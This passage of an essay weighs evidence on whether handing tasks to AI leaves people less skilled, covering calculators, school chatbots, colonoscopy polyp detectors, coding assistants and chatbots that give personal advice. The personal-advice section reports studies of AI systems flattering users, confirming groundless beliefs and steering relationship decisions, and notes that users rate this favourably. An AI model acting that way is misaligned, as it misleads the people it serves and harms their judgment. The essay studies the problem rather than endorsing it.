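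Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, similarly distinguishes skills such as basket-weaving or coding from the core capacities to know, create, form relationships and exert one's will. She thinks people learn to value a capacity through long practice, usually with a mentor who already values it. Someone who has developed it only slightly may therefore see no reason to develop it further. If Ferdman is right, a person who has always let an assistant settle her dilemmas might feel no regret, but only because she never learned to value settling them herself.

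The philosopher John Danaher gave a qualified defense of AI assistants in *Toward an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018). He examined the complaints that assistants dehumanize people, weaken their minds, reduce their autonomy and damage their relationships, and found some legitimate concerns but no decisive objection. Losing a mental ability matters if using it is valuable in itself, or if the person will need it when the assistant isn't there. Otherwise, handing over the task may do no harm. He also pointed out that other people and technologies influenced our choices long before AI did. In 2017, he and Miles Brundage had argued that assistants might be especially useful to poor people, because constant worry about money takes up so much of their attention.

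Danaher was writing mostly about help with searching, planning and messages. People can now also ask an AI system whether to leave their spouse or what would make their life worthwhile. They have long taken such questions to friends and priests, and critics have long worried about it. In his 1784 essay on enlightenment, Immanuel Kant complained of people who relied on a book for their understanding, a pastor for their conscience and a doctor for their diet, so that they never had to make an effort themselves. He considered this a failure of courage.

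Advice from a friend or a priest differs from an AI's in some ways. A friend may have known the person asking for twenty years and will have to face them if the advice turns out badly. A priest openly belongs to a church, so the person can find out what he is likely to recommend and why. An AI trained partly on users' approval may tell people what they want to hear. But friends flatter too, an AI can learn a great deal about someone from a long record of conversations, and a company can publish the values it trains into its system. These are differences of degree, and some could disappear.

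One difference between AI and human advisers that may last is that an AI system may give a thousand people much the same advice, while a thousand friends would give them all kinds. If the system is mistaken about what makes a life go well, the people who ask it may all make the same mistake. This could matter a lot to a society even if the advice is no worse for any one person than a friend's would have been.

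Good advisers also know when not to recommend a choice. Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, told guides to his *Spiritual Exercises* not to push people toward one way of life over another. An AI system could do the same by asking questions and setting out considerations without giving a verdict. The philosopher Alison Hills argued in 2009 that a person can learn from a reliable friend that something is wrong and still not understand why, which leaves her less able to judge the next case. Paulina Sliwa defended moral advice in 2012, partly because people are often too involved in a situation to judge it well alone. Both can be right, since a woman who is too angry with her brother to think clearly should probably ask somebody, and it's better if she can explain the answer afterwards. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), on AI use that leaves people with less control over their lives, likewise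 holds that deferring to an AI is not inherently a problem.

So advice about ends doesn't differ in kind when it comes from an AI, but delegating ends does differ in kind from delegating means. When the analyst delegates a report, she still wants accurate reports and short working days, and she can check whether she is getting them. If she lets a delegate decide what she should want, it also sets the standard by which she will judge the result. The working definition of a regrettable outcome relies on standards that don't merely result from the drift, and if the delegate has replaced all of those, she has none left to judge the outcome by. Hardly anyone delegates that much, and everyone gets some standards from parents and friends. Her ability to question those standards later protects her.

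Davidson would go further than Danaher in handing decisions to AI. He thinks it could be a grave mistake to withhold control from AI systems that are wiser and less selfish than people, and he compares human decision-makers to a ten-year-old in charge of big decisions. He may be right about running a power grid or even drafting a law. But good parents who decide for a ten-year-old also teach her to decide for herself, and they expect to stop making her decisions eventually.

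### How much of the premise is true

Present AI systems differ most clearly from other delegates in their breadth. One assistant can already write a letter, choose a restaurant and suggest what to do next, which no calculator or doctor does. So far, people have lost skills altogether only in isolated crafts, and simpler machines have caused such losses too. This would become a new problem if AI took over most of the work that beginners learn from.

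Delegating to AI is unlikely to end mutual dependence unless people delegate nearly everything. As long as companies compete for customers and employers need workers, a person who relies on AI has much the same protection as one who relies on a baker. If AI did nearly all the work, she would have to rely on property, votes and the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines. An AI's advice about which goals to pursue is the same kind of thing as a friend's or a priest's, however much people delegate.

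The economist can therefore keep the narrower premise that delegating particular tasks to AI is like dividing labor among people, as long as people go on earning a living, training successors and deciding for themselves what they want. This premise applies to the analyst's reports. Delegating them may still trap her through its effects on her later returns and her judgment, but using a human ghostwriter could have trapped her in the same way.

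## The conditions applied to calculators, colonoscopy, programming and personal advice

Calculators, polyp detectors, coding assistants and chatbots that give advice do things people used to do for themselves. Four questions help tell which of them are traps. Does the return on delegating fall as the user's skill falls? Could people take the task back? Can anyone still judge the result? Would the people involved have chosen the total amount of delegation if they had seen it in advance?

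Most of the evidence comes from tests of people after researchers remove the AI. These tests measure the return on doing the task oneself, which fell as far for the family that stopped growing beans as for the analyst. So a low score isn't enough to identify a trap. We also need to know how well people do with the AI once their skill has faded.

### Calculators

In 1986 the education researchers Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies of calculators in schools. Pupils who used them alongside ordinary lessons generally kept up their pencil-and-paper skills, and average pupils often improved. In grade 4, however, heavy use seemed to hold average pupils back in basic arithmetic. Aimee Ellington pooled 54 studies in 2003 and looked separately at tests with and without a calculator. Pupils who had calculators in both lessons and tests got better at calculating and at solving problems.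 Results were mixed for pupils who had calculators in lessons but not in tests, but she found no sign that calculators had harmed their skills.

The teachers in these studies mostly kept teaching arithmetic, so the results are little evidence of what would happen if a school stopped. The Hechinger Report's *Do calculators add up* quotes a 2008 warning by a US advisory panel that children would be less fluent in arithmetic to the extent that calculators kept it from becoming automatic.

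A calculator multiplies equally well for everyone, so how much people gain from one hardly depends on their skill at long multiplication, but it does depend on knowing what to multiply and noticing when an answer is absurd. Suppose a shopkeeper wants 48 × 21 but types 48 × 210 and gets 10,080. If she knows that 50 × 20 is 1,000, she will see that something went wrong. Rough estimation takes far less practice than long multiplication, and it preserves most of the calculator's benefit to her. If she ever needs long multiplication again, any school textbook explains it.

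### Chatbots in school

Unlike a calculator, a chatbot can also decide which calculation to do. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a trial by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues published in its final form in 2025, tested how this affects learning among nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. The sessions covered about 15 percent of the math curriculum in three grades. In each session, pupils practiced problems on material they had already studied, then took an exam without any aids. One group practiced with GPT Base, a chat interface similar to ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions, written with teachers' help, to give hints instead of answers. The rest had only their notes and textbook.

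| Compared with notes and textbook only | Practice problems | Exam without aids |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48 percent better | 17 percent worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127 percent better | About the same |

Pupils with GPT Base often just asked for the solution and copied it. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, GPT Base's answers were right only 51 percent of the time, and many pupils therefore copied mistakes they couldn't recognize or didn't look for. They also didn't think they had learned less, so this is a clear case of a negative internality. Current models would get nearly all of these problems right. Pupils would copy fewer mistakes but have less reason to work anything out, so the loss in learning could grow as easily as shrink.

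The pupils with GPT Base failed to gain a skill that the others were gaining, rather than losing one they already had. Park and colleagues mistakenly treat the 17 percent as forgetting over four sessions and calculate a rate of decay from it. Someone who has lost a skill can usually relearn it faster than a beginner can learn it, and she may remember what good work looked like. A pupil who never had the skill has neither advantage. Comparing her unaided scores over time won't reveal the problem either, because they may be rising, only more slowly than they would have with practice.

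School is also unusual because nobody needs the answers to practice problems. The pupil does them to learn to solve such problems herself, so her unaided score measures most of what she is there to gain. If the skill is worth having, a lower unaided score after using AI comes close to showing that the AI left her worse off. An employer who wants finished reports can't draw the same conclusion from an employee's unaided score.

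Newer trials show that chatbots can help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half of them were allowed to use any AI tool, and about two thirds of that half used one. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the group with access scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the control group's average of 56.3 percent. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, and they wrote somewhat better essays unaided.

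Students who used the AI spent 12 percent less time writing and 10 percent more time reading and searching, so it seems to have freed time for study. Those who mostly asked it for explanations kept their gains when they later worked alone, while those who had it draft the essay then wrote no better than the control group. But students chose how to use it, and perhaps the keener ones asked for explanations. The trial also covered only one short session, and a student who expects a test in half an hour has more reason to learn than one with an essay due on Friday.

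Teachers can also delegate to AI. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, by Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, reports a trial that randomly gave some teachers in a chain of Turkish schools an AI tool, which most of them used to prepare lectures and exercises. The trial covered 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils, according to FutureEd. Pupils whose teachers had the tool found their courses less interesting, and their motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations, a small effect. Most of this loss is an externality, because it falls on the pupils while the teacher saves time.

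### Skills and basic abilities

In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) expect people who hand over all the practice in a learned skill, such as arithmetic or flying a plane, to lose it or never acquire it. They are less worried about the basic abilities that underlie all skills, such as working memory and selective attention, because these barely respond to training. People who do memory exercises get better at those exercises and at little else. If extra mental work does so little to raise a basic ability, giving up one kind of mental work may do little to lower it. Handing over schoolwork may therefore do less damage to children's minds in general than some people fear.

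This is a reasonable guess, though it doesn't strictly follow. Extra food won't make a well-fed child taller, but hunger will make her shorter. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that schooling seems to raise basic abilities a little, and they leave open whether relying on AI for decades, or from early childhood, could lower them. Appiah mentions a British survey in which younger people used AI more and scored lower on a test of critical thinking. We can't tell from such a survey whether using AI lowered their scores or whether people who think less critically use AI more.

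If Cash and colleagues are right that people mostly lose the particular skills they stop using, it makes sense to judge each kind of delegation separately.

### Colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals track the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one, because patients of doctors with higher detection rates get fewer cancers later. AI systems now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes.

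*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after. The drop was about six percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5.

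Performance fell at about the time the AI arrived, but a before-and-after study like this can't show whether it would have fallen anyway. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the free capacity to do nearly twice as many colonoscopies as before. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The later patients were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, though the fall remained after adjusting for age and sex. At one center, the detection rate fell by 12 points from an unusually high 39.7 percent, and unusually high rates tend to drop back toward the average anyway. A comparison with centers that went through the same winter without AI would have been much more convincing.

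Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had been practicing medicine for almost 28 years on average, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognize a polyp. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less focused and less motivated. In an experiment they cite, doctors moved their eyes less when an AI was marking polyps.

### Whether the polyp detector is always on

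On days when the AI was on, doctors at the same Polish centers found adenomas in 25.3 percent of 734 examinations. That is about 13 percent higher than the 22.4 percent they found on other days, but about 11 percent lower than the 28.4 percent they found before the AI arrived. The difference between 25.3 and 28.4 could be chance, even after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. If the figures are taken at face value, though, the doctors are in the same position as the analyst, who now does better by delegating than by working unaided, but does worse either way than when she started.

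Results from randomized trials are more favorable to AI. *Comparative Efficacy of Different AI Systems for Polyp Detection by Size* (2026) cites a pooled analysis of 28 trials with 23,861 patients, in which AI raised the detection rate by 20 percent and more than halved the share of adenomas that doctors missed. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, which pools 48 trials, reports a gain of 26 percent for ENDO-AID, the system the Polish centers used. Appiah weighs a gain of this size against the fall in unaided detection and concludes that working with AI is plainly beneficial.

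He may be right, but Budzyń and colleagues point out that trials may exaggerate what AI adds. Doctors in the control group often use AI with their other patients, which may have already lowered their unaided detection.

Suppose unaided detection does fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. If AI raises the original rate by a fifth, doctors using it find adenomas in about 34 percent of examinations, and a clinic does better than before as long as the AI is running for slightly more than half of its patients. But if AI raises the lower rate by a fifth, they find adenomas in only about 27 percent, and the clinic does worse than before even if the AI never fails. So we need to know both how often the AI will be available and which rate it improves on.

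Finding more growths may also matter less than it sounds, because most of the extra ones are five millimeters or less, and growths that small seldom become dangerous. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested AI with 1,356 people in places where doctors already found many adenomas, and saw a clear gain only in one subgroup. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomized trial has yet shown that AI reduces cases of bowel cancer or deaths from it. The Polish losses may also matter less than they sound, since the doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

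### Taking the AI away again

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The study counted examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of five millimeters or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
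|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9 percent | 39.5 percent | 36.3 percent |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3 percent | 26.7 percent | 27.2 percent |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group performed significantly differently than at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped altogether, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off.

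The trial can't rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the results fit anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. The inexperienced doctors started the final phase an average of about 17 months after the first and would normally have improved in that time, so unchanged performance could mean they had failed to learn. Still, the trial is reassuring, and it is the best evidence so far that doctors can go back to doing the task without AI.

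Aided detection may also fall with use. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, a conference abstract, covers 1,700 examinations in Montreal. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 49.9 percent of their first three patients of the day and 39.9 percent of later ones, perhaps because they grew tired of the alerts. Without AI, the rate stayed near 40 percent all day. Even with later patients, doctors did about as well with AI as without it, and detection seems to recover overnight, so this looks more like a nuisance than a trap.

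A doctor doesn't see the adenomas she misses, so she can't judge her own vigilance from experience. Her hospital can judge it by comparing detection rates or having a colleague repeat some examinations. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, recommend tracking detection with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. They think doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall, which could make a loss of vigilance harmless. But they don't measure this shift, and in Poland detection with AI was no higher than before AI was introduced.

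Patients would presumably vote for whichever arrangement prevents more cancers. They can't yet know which one that is.

### Programming

In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, which reports a trial at Anthropic. They recruited 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, who knew the Python language but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone wrote two short pieces of code with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could write the code for them. Those with the assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others. They finished the coding only about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance.

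The programmers who left most of the work to the AI, or kept asking it to fix their errors, scored below 40 percent on average. Those who asked it to explain things scored 65 percent or more. As in the undergraduate trial, people chose their own way of working, so part of the gap may come from differences that already existed between them.

Like the Turkish exam, the quiz measured a skill that people had failed to gain. But the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, and that skill also affects how much a programmer gains from delegating, because someone who can't find errors can do little to check what an AI wrote. Nobody tested whether the low scorers later got worse results with AI.

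Other studies suggest that programmers misjudge how much AI helps them. Neil Perry and colleagues reported in 2023 that programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code on most of their tasks than programmers without one, and were more likely to believe that it was secure. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, 16 experienced developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but thought it had made them about 20 percent faster. AI systems have improved so much since then that these figures are a poor guide to how useful they are now. The misjudgment is more troubling, because people may not even know which option works better today. A meliorator who makes that mistake can delegate too much even when there is no internality.

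Many programmers think their skill has simply moved up a level. Appiah cites a 2024 study in which people using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, spent less time writing code and more time assessing it. Something similar happened decades ago, when compilers took over translating programs into machine instructions. Few programmers today could do that translation by hand, and hardly any mind that they can't.

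But a compiler follows exact instructions and almost never gets them wrong, while a request in English leaves gaps that an AI has to fill with guesses. Someone has to notice the bad guesses, and people have usually learned to do that by writing code. AI may also take over the level above writing code. If it designs the program too, the programmer can move up to deciding what the program is for, but it is hard to see where she would go after that.

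In a securities filing covered by Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions that month. It also reported that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic sells Claude and has a reason to advertise such figures, and they don't show who made the important decisions. But no one can read 45 times as much code with the same care, so much of the checking must now fall to automated tests, other AI systems and spot checks. That can work well if somebody verifies that these checks catch errors. Otherwise, a drop in reported errors could mean that people are catching fewer of them.

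Like the early farmers, Anthropic's engineers would find it hard to go back. They couldn't write 45 times as much code by hand, and they would have to maintain a huge amount of code that no person wrote. But the company measures and publishes the total, so its managers can hardly be growing more dependent on AI without knowing it.

The view that skill moves up a level is therefore most convincing for people who learned to program before AI could do it for them. A beginner who starts at the higher level may never acquire the skills she needs to work there. Perhaps she can learn them by studying and testing AI-written code, as editors learn from other people's books, but the trial by Shen and Tamkin suggests she won't learn them by accepting any code that runs.

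### Personal advice

*Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues' paper on AI use that leaves people with less control over their lives, examines about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers used AI to classify the conversations by whether Claude might be distorting what the user believed, valued or did. Claude could distort a user's beliefs by confirming a groundless suspicion. It could replace her own judgment of her relationship by declaring her partner "toxic", and if it wrote the whole breakup message, it could lead her to do something she wouldn't otherwise have done.

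| What might be distorted | Rate of severe cases | Cases per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | About 770 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | About 480 |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | About 170 |

Milder cases were far more common, at roughly one in 50 to 70 conversations, and were concentrated in personal subjects such as relationships and health. These are rates of potential harm, since the researchers usually couldn't see what people did after the chat.

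How users rated potentially harmful conversations is more worrying than how often those conversations occurred. Sharma and colleagues looked at a separate set of conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more favorably than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's words or adopted its value judgments, and some users expressed regret. But ratings stayed high when users seemed to have come to believe something false.

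This looks a lot like a primrose path, because the conversation is pleasant now and the user discovers the harm later or never. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2025. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make up, yet they rated its answers as better and were more inclined to use it again. If companies train their systems on such ratings, they may be training them to give worse advice.

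But none of this shows that anyone is getting worse at running their own life. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations and didn't follow people, so they couldn't tell whether a thousand conversations came from a thousand users or from one user who kept coming back. Only the second would be cumulative delegation. People who rate their conversations may also differ from other users. Nobody has tested whether long-term users make worse decisions alone, or whether they get less out of an AI's advice than they did at first.

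Cash and colleagues' distinction doesn't settle this, because judging whether to forgive a sister probably draws on basic abilities, but people also learn it by making such decisions and living with the results. The learned part could fade, or fail to develop in someone who has asked a chatbot about every quarrel since she was twelve.

A person who asks AI for personal advice can usually go back to deciding for herself whenever she likes, but she can't undo what she has already done on that advice, such as sending a message that ended her marriage. Judging the advice is harder, because she will never know how the marriage would have gone otherwise, and personal decisions have no measure comparable to the detection rates hospitals keep for colonoscopies. She can at least ask a friend who knows her and has no stake in the AI's answer. Most users probably have no objection to a total of a few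 useful conversations a week, but those who expressed regret evidently would have chosen differently.

### A trial that could show a trap

For each of these uses of AI, nobody has yet measured whether the return on delegating falls as a person's skill falls. Researchers could randomly assign people to delegate or practice for a year, then test everyone with and without AI.

| | Tested with AI | Tested without AI |
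|---|---|---|
| Delegated for a year | A | B |
| Kept practicing | C | D |

Most studies compare B with D, or with the same people's earlier scores. If B is lower, people who delegated have lost a skill or failed to gain one. If A is lower than C, the loss also makes them worse at using the AI. Even that might be acceptable, because practice takes time that people could spend on something else. The clearest sign of a trap would be if A were lower than D, because people who delegated would then do worse with AI than they could have done without it. Researchers could add a group that delegates only some of the work, to test whether partial delegation beats both full delegation and none.

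The Polish study gave rough estimates of 25.3 percent for A, 22.4 percent for B and 28.4 percent for D, but none came from a comparison between randomly assigned groups of doctors. It had no estimate of C, which would require the same doctors to use AI with their old vigilance intact. Reliable figures would require a large trial. By the usual formula, researchers need about 1,250 colonoscopies in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 30 to 25 percent, and more if doctors differ a lot from one another.

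The trial has to test people working with the AI, since the AI's score alone can be misleading. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent on written medical cases. Doctors who could use it scored 76 percent, and those who couldn't scored 74 percent. Sánchez recommends measuring doctors' performance both with and without AI.

Researchers could plant errors to test whether people can still judge the work, and take the AI away for several months to see how quickly the skill returns. They could also tell people the likely results beforehand, ask how much they would want to delegate, and ask again at the end. Until someone runs such trials, the verdicts on AI have to be provisional.

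| Case | Does the return on delegating fall with skill? | Can people take the task back? | Can anyone judge the result? | Would they have chosen the total? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculators | Hardly, if people can still estimate | Yes, with some practice | Yes, by estimating or recalculating | Mostly yes | Good specialization |
| Chatbots that do pupils' schoolwork | Probably, since pupils copied wrong answers | Yes, but later lessons build on what they missed | Teachers can, with unaided exams | No, if they wanted to learn | A trap; hints and explanations avoid most of it |
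| AI in colonoscopy | Unknown; the Polish figures hint at it | Probably, within months | Hospitals can, by tracking detection | Yes, if it prevents more cancers | Probably good where AI is always on and truly adds to detection; otherwise doubtful |
| AI in programming, for experienced people | Probably, where they have to check the code | Partly; they couldn't keep up the same output | Yes, while people test the tools that check the code | Often, where a company tracks the total | Good specialization so far |
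| AI in programming, for beginners | Probably, since they are weak at finding errors | They never had the skill to take back | Often not by themselves | Unclear | A likely trap unless they also learn to explain and test code |
| Personal advice | Unknown | Usually, though not the decisions already made | Poorly | Most probably yes, but some users regret it | Harmless for most as far as anyone knows; a trap for some |
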